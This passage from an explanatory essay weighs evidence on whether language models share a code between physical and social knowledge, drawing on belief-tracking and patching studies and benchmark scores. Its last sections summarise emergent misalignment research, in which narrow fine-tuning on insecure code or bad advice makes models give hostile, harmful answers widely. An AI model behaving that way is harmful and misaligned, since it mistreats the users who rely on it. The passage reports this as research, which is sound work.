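For English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language was worth 0.9 percent in the smaller model and 5.9 percent in the larger. Gaber and colleagues then replaced each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent, keeping the Arabic grammar and word order, and the figure rose to about 12.5 percent in both models. A shuffled dictionary gave only 3 percent in the smaller model. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because a curve that fits the accuracy data better gives a rise from 0.15 to 0.5 percent in the smaller model. The researchers prefer the simpler estimate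 because the curve's parameters are hard to separate, but the dictionary helps under both methods.

### What this means for separate codes

These models therefore have a translation between their two codes but don't use it to pool what they learn, unlike Kuhn's bilingual, who can use two vocabularies with no translation between them. In terms of the four readings, such a model has separate codes, but "no translation" is false of it. So if a language model can describe grief in terms of weight and pressure, or a researcher can fit a map from its vectors for heat to its vectors for anger, that would not prove that the two domains share a code.

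Separate storage doesn't mean that a model can't use the facts together, either. Gemini could answer a question in one language from an article in another, and GPT-4 could reverse a fact that was in the prompt. The difficulty in these cases is retrieving facts from the weights for use in the current computation. So a large model could have a semantic hub, with a common format for different languages in its middle layers, and still fail to recall a fact it learned in German when asked in Hindi, because the hub can hold a fact only after the model has retrieved it.

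Two vocabularies, or a biography and a set of questions, can cover the same facts, but the physical and human domains have much less in common. A model could duplicate only what those two domains share, such as degree, cause and order in time.

English text about both domains also uses the same tokens for much of this common content. "More", "because" and "before" mean nearly the same thing in a sentence about a landslide as in one about a divorce. Models most reliably formed separate stores when the two kinds of text had no tokens in common, which is not the case here. The results with separate vocabularies are therefore weaker evidence about the two domains than their severity suggests, though the biography experiment shows that models can fail to share information even when the vocabulary is common.

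Howe and Wingate's three-run comparison could test this. One model would learn from physical text alone, another from physical and human text with a shared vocabulary, and a third from the same mixture with a separate vocabulary for each domain. If the second learned the physical text no better than the third, it would share very little between the domains. If the second did better, some of the benefit would come from grammar, so researchers would also need to repeat the comparison with two physical subjects, such as metals and weather.

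## Problems and training effects that cross from one domain to the other

Ordinary stories can test the strongest reading of the claim, that models make no joint use of different domains. Suppose John puts a book in a box, and while he is out someone moves it to a basket. To predict where John will look, a model has to keep track of where the book was, where it is now and what John saw. This is a false-belief story, like the earlier one about Tom's keys, and it requires joint use on a small scale.

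### How a model keeps track of beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how three models with 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters answer questions about simpler stories. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what Bob believes the bottle contains. If it is asked about Carla's cup instead, it should answer "coffee" only if the story says Bob could see her, and "unknown" otherwise.

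The model with 70 billion parameters, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, seems to answer in four steps:

1. It labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
2. At the token "beer", it stores copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle beside the label for the beer.
3. The question names Bob and the bottle, so copies of their labels reach the last token. Attention finds the drink with matching labels and brings back that drink's own label, "first drink".
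4. Attention then uses "first drink" to find the token "beer" and copies the word to the last token.

The best evidence comes from a patching experiment on the last step. The original question asked what was in Carla's cup, and the answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. In another story, Carla came first and filled her cup with tea, so the answer was the first drink. The researchers copied the activity at the last token from this story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the last token held the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was wrong for both questions. This makes sense if the last token held only "first drink" at that stage, and the model then looked up that drink in the original story.

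Sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" connect a physical event with what someone knows. The researchers took the model's activity on a sentence saying that a character could see and used it to replace the activity on one saying that he could not. The model's answer then changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. The replacement worked on the sentence's tokens in layers 10 to 23 and on the question's tokens after layer 31. In the layers between, it worked only when they replaced both, which suggests that the model was using the question's tokens there to fetch information from the sentence.

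However, Bob and Carla are always either right about what a container holds or know nothing about it, so the model doesn't have to separate belief from fact. For example, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?"

Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same steps in BigToM, an existing set of stories that does include false beliefs. But in BigToM the model represented the answer's label in a very different part of its activity. It therefore seems to have two codes for the same kind of label, even though both sets of stories are about beliefs. If one set had been about objects and the other about people, the difference could easily have looked like a barrier between the domains.

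### One code for facts and beliefs about them

To compare belief with physical fact, the two have to disagree. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They asked either what Anna thinks or what is true, and looked for the part of the model's activity that determined the colour in the answer. They tested a candidate part by swapping it between two texts:

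h(new) = P h(donor) + (I − P) h(original)

Here P is a matrix that keeps only the candidate part of a vector, and I − P keeps the rest. If the stream had two numbers and P kept the first, swapping from (5, 1) into (2, 7) would give (5, 7). The researchers trained P so that the swap made the model answer with the donor's colour.

They then took the part they had found using questions about belief and swapped it while asking about reality, and vice versa. The swap kept 87 to 95 percent of its original effect in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, compared with about 3 percent for a random part of the same size. It should have had little effect if the models encoded believed and real colours separately. Replacing the colours with materials gave a similar result in the largest model.

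The models distinguish belief from reality with other signals, at the last token of the question. For example, suppose Anna believes the cup is blue, but the model would complete "The cup is" with "red". The researchers copied one of these signals to the end of the question from a separate text in which someone believes that a different object is green. The model then answered "blue", never "green". Copying a second signal made the model answer with the real colour instead. Each signal had at most 28 percent of its usual effect when the researchers used it in place of the other.

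The models also need these signals in normal use. When the researchers removed the belief signal from one model, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96 percent to zero. Removing the reality signal lowered accuracy on questions about reality from 100 to 2 percent, while removing a random part of the same size did almost nothing.

This is good evidence against separate codes for one kind of content. The models use the same code for "red" whether it is the colour of a cup or the colour somebody thinks it is. They also have a signal like the one Kuhn's bilingual needs to keep two vocabularies apart, but theirs separates two uses of one vocabulary.

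But the beliefs in the experiment were about colours, so it doesn't test whether the models encode anger or obligation in a form that physical reasoning can use. It also relied on a few short templates. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models met the researchers' standard for answering both kinds of question correctly on only one of five samples of texts, although the shared code appeared in all five.

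The division between belief and reality may not have much to do with people, either. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele, Wen and Han report the same arrangement for paintings, memories and hypothetical situations. If a flower is red in reality and purple in a portrait, the model seems to keep the two apart much as it does fact and belief. The boundary would then be between what is actual and what is not, and a portrait would fall on the same side as a belief even though it is a physical object.

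Other studies also find separate signals for belief and reality. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents findings by an AI system of the same name, describes two separable groups of attention heads that models use for beliefs. In one example, the prompt describes James as falsely believing antibiotics treat malaria. Amplifying one group helped the model give the correct medical fact when asked about reality.

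### Correct answers from surface patterns

A sceptic might reply that none of this requires knowledge of minds or objects. False-belief stories are common in psychology textbooks and online, so a model could learn that the right answer is usually the object's first location. Steele and colleagues note that earlier models solved standard false-belief tasks but failed on versions with small changes that would not have affected a person's answer. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this fragility also appears in models' internal representations. Those of the true state of affairs are fairly stable, but those of a character's beliefs change with irrelevant details of the prompt.

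Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models on 192 versions of stories like the one about John's book. They varied whether the character saw the move, which place the text mentioned first and which it mentioned last. Each story mentioned both places equally often. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places as the next word.

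Only 14 of the models were reliably sensitive to what the character had seen. The best model, which had 13 billion parameters, was 74.5 percent accurate, compared with 82.7 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Larger models did better, but all the models were small by current standards.

Both people and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". The size of this effect in people was within the range for the models, so the statistics of language could in principle explain it. But what the character had seen affected people's answers more than it affected any model's.

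So surface patterns probably contribute to models' answers, but they alone don't easily explain several results. The sensitive models could not have got their results by repeating the last place mentioned, because Trott and colleagues balanced the order of the places. Steele and colleagues also controlled for copying. On questions about what one person thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94 percent when the text mentioned only one colour and 28 percent when it mentioned two. The larger models, however, could choose correctly between two colours on simpler questions. When the researchers changed which of two painters a character had watched, those models changed their answer about the believed colour in about 99 percent of cases.

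The answer "beer" in the patching experiment is also hard for the sceptic to explain. Memorising which kind of answer goes with which kind of story would not lead a model to give this answer. The model was following a procedure, though the procedure may have only matched labels, without a theory of what people think.

The objection also does less damage to the argument about joint use than it might seem. A model that has learned from text that people look for things where they last saw them must still combine that pattern with the book's location and what John saw. If changing either fact changes the answer in the right way, the model has used both.

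### Scores on physical and social concepts

False-belief stories require very little physical knowledge. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, testing 20 models on 4,374 items in 11 areas. Each item has two contexts and two conclusions. For example, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, the piano is on his right, and if he turns right, it is on his left. A model gets full marks if it assigns each conclusion a higher probability after its matching context than after the other one. Guessing gives a score of 50 percent.

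| Area | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | 85.9% | 94.5% | 100.0% |
| Social properties | 83.9% | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| Material dynamics | 81.6% | 88.5% | 91.1% |
| Social relations | 76.1% | 85.6% | 99.2% |
| Quantitative properties | 72.5% | 82.3% | 98.6% |
| Physical dynamics | 70.6% | 92.0% | 83.3% |
| Agent properties | 68.3% | 77.8% | 97.5% |
| Physical interactions | 67.2% | 75.9% | 91.0% |
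| Material properties | 66.9% | 75.5% | 92.1% |
| Physical relations | 62.7% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Spatial relations | 61.5% | 74.9% | 95.8% |

The average model scored about 82 percent across the three social areas and 68 percent across the six concerning materials, space and physical events. But people also did worse on the physical items, by about 9 points. The models trailed people by 18 points in the social areas and 22 in the physical ones, a small difference.

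Surface features also account for some of the variation. A program that only compared the words in a context with the words in a conclusion scored 39 percent, worse than guessing. Yet the models, unlike people, tended to do better where the program did better. When the researchers controlled for wording, length and item design, the subject still mattered, but material dynamics, such as whether someone can fold or pour a thing, were easier than any of the social areas.

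All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show what current models know. They also don't show whether models represent the two domains in different formats, since a model can do badly on spatial relations because it has learned less about them. Most items test one concept. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that future work combine items into longer scenarios that draw on both physical and social knowledge.

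### What a joint test has to control for

In such a scenario, Ben might need his soup to stay hot. Ana wants either to help him or to spite him, and she has either a dry wool blanket or a cold wet cloth. The question is whether she will wrap it around the pot. She will if she wants to help and has the blanket, or if she wants to spite him and has the cloth. Otherwise, she won't. A model that uses only Ana's motive, or only the effect of the wrapping on the soup, can do no better than guess.

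The score on these problems means little without scores on the parts. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time about the effect of the wrapping and 80 percent of the time about what Ana wants to happen to the soup. If its mistakes on the two parts are independent, it gets both parts right on

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

or 72 percent of the problems. Its overall accuracy is lower than on either part, but this is what we'd expect from a model with no barrier between the domains. A joint score near 72 percent therefore shows no barrier, while one far below it would suggest that something prevents the model from combining the two.

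The mistakes may not be independent, since a confusing story might cause both. But the model is wrong about the wrapping on 10 percent of the problems and about Ana on 20 percent. It therefore gets both parts right on at least 70 percent of the problems, if the mistakes never overlap, and at most 80 percent, if they overlap as much as possible. A joint score of 55 percent would need another explanation.

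When a question has only two possible answers, the expected score is slightly higher because two mistakes can cancel out. A model that treats wool as something that cools soup, and Ana's spite as kindness, will still correctly predict that she won't use the blanket. If the mistakes are independent, this adds 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percentage points, for an expected score of 74 percent. The test also needs enough problems. With 400 of them, a model whose true accuracy is 72 percent will usually score between about 68 and 76 percent.

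A low joint score could have nothing to do with the domains, because two-step problems are harder than one-step problems. Researchers would also need problems that combine two physical steps and problems that combine two steps about people, with similar scores on the individual steps. If all three kinds fell equally far below the expected score, the model would have trouble combining any two steps. A barrier between the domains should lower scores most on problems that combine a physical step with a step about people. Researchers should also compare immediate answers with answers after written reasoning, which could get round a barrier.

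The same reasoning applies to a dispute over the altered false-belief stories. In some of them, the container is transparent, so the character can see what is inside regardless of the label. Ivanova and colleagues point out that a model that still attributes a false belief may be failing to infer a mental state, or it may not know what "transparent" implies. The best EWoK score for material properties, which include transparency, was 75.5 percent. If that model guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 51 percent of the answers and guessed half of the other 49 percent correctly. Ignorance of materials could then explain many of the failures without any barrier between physical and social knowledge.

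As with the bilingual historian, passing a joint test would not show that the domains share a code. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) uses two hand-written programs to model an experiment in which an agent jumps over a medium wall to reach one target but only over a low wall to reach another, and then has to choose between the targets. One program is written in a language for simulating physics and represents the agent's body but no psychology, while the other is written in a language for reasoning about minds and represents what the agent wants but no physics. Together they can model the choice, presumably because they need to exchange only a few quantities, such as the effort of a jump.

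### Training on one subject and answers about another

If extra training on one subject changes what a model does with another, the two must share something inside the model. Most of the evidence from such training is indirect because it concerns code, which belongs to neither domain.

An early result suggested that training on code helps models track physical objects. As *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) recounts, Kim and Schuster found in 2023 that models trained only on text, with up to 175 billion parameters, could not track which objects were in which boxes. GPT-3.5, which was specialised for code, was the first model that could. But the 2026 paper reports that tracking emerges in models with fewer than a billion parameters, so heavy training on code may not be necessary.

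Training on mathematics would be similarly indirect, and training on science would be closer to the physical domain. With either, an improvement in social reasoning would be hard to interpret. The model might have learned to write longer arguments or to follow the format of a test, both of which help with almost any question. A loss could mean only that the new training had overwritten older knowledge. A fair comparison would give a second copy of the model the same amount of training, in the same format, on an unrelated subject.

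In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly much more widely. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises the original finding by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful or hostile answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views. The model could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training had not simply removed its safeguards.

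Later researchers produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They could do it with a single rank-1 adapter, an unusually small change to a model. If W is one of the model's weight matrices and h is its input, the adapter changes the output from Wh to

Wh + (a · h) b

where a and b are two vectors that the model learns in training. The adapter reads one number from the input, a · h, and adds that amount of one fixed vector, b. With a = (1, 0), b = (0, 2) and h = (3, 5), it adds 3 × (0, 2) = (0, 6). Every effect of the training on the model's answers must therefore begin with different amounts of the same vector.

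This is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowledge of each subject is inaccessible to the others. But it doesn't necessarily show a connection between physical and human knowledge, because giving a user insecure code or dangerous medical advice, as in the training examples, also means treating that person badly. The model may have learned to be careless or malicious towards people and then applied this to other questions about people, in which case the effect would have stayed within the human domain. Training on false but harmless statements about metals would be a better test, because the errors are physical and don't involve mistreating anyone.

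The effect is also uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that some questions drew much worse answers than others. They could partly predict which ones from the model's activity on those questions before the narrow training, so the spread seems to depend on how the model already represented each question. Training also changed the model's activity in moderately to highly similar directions on the training prompts and the test questions, as we'd expect if both drew on something shared. But narrow training might change the model's activity in much the same direction on every prompt, including those it answers as well as before, so the similarity alone doesn't show that these changes caused the bad answers.
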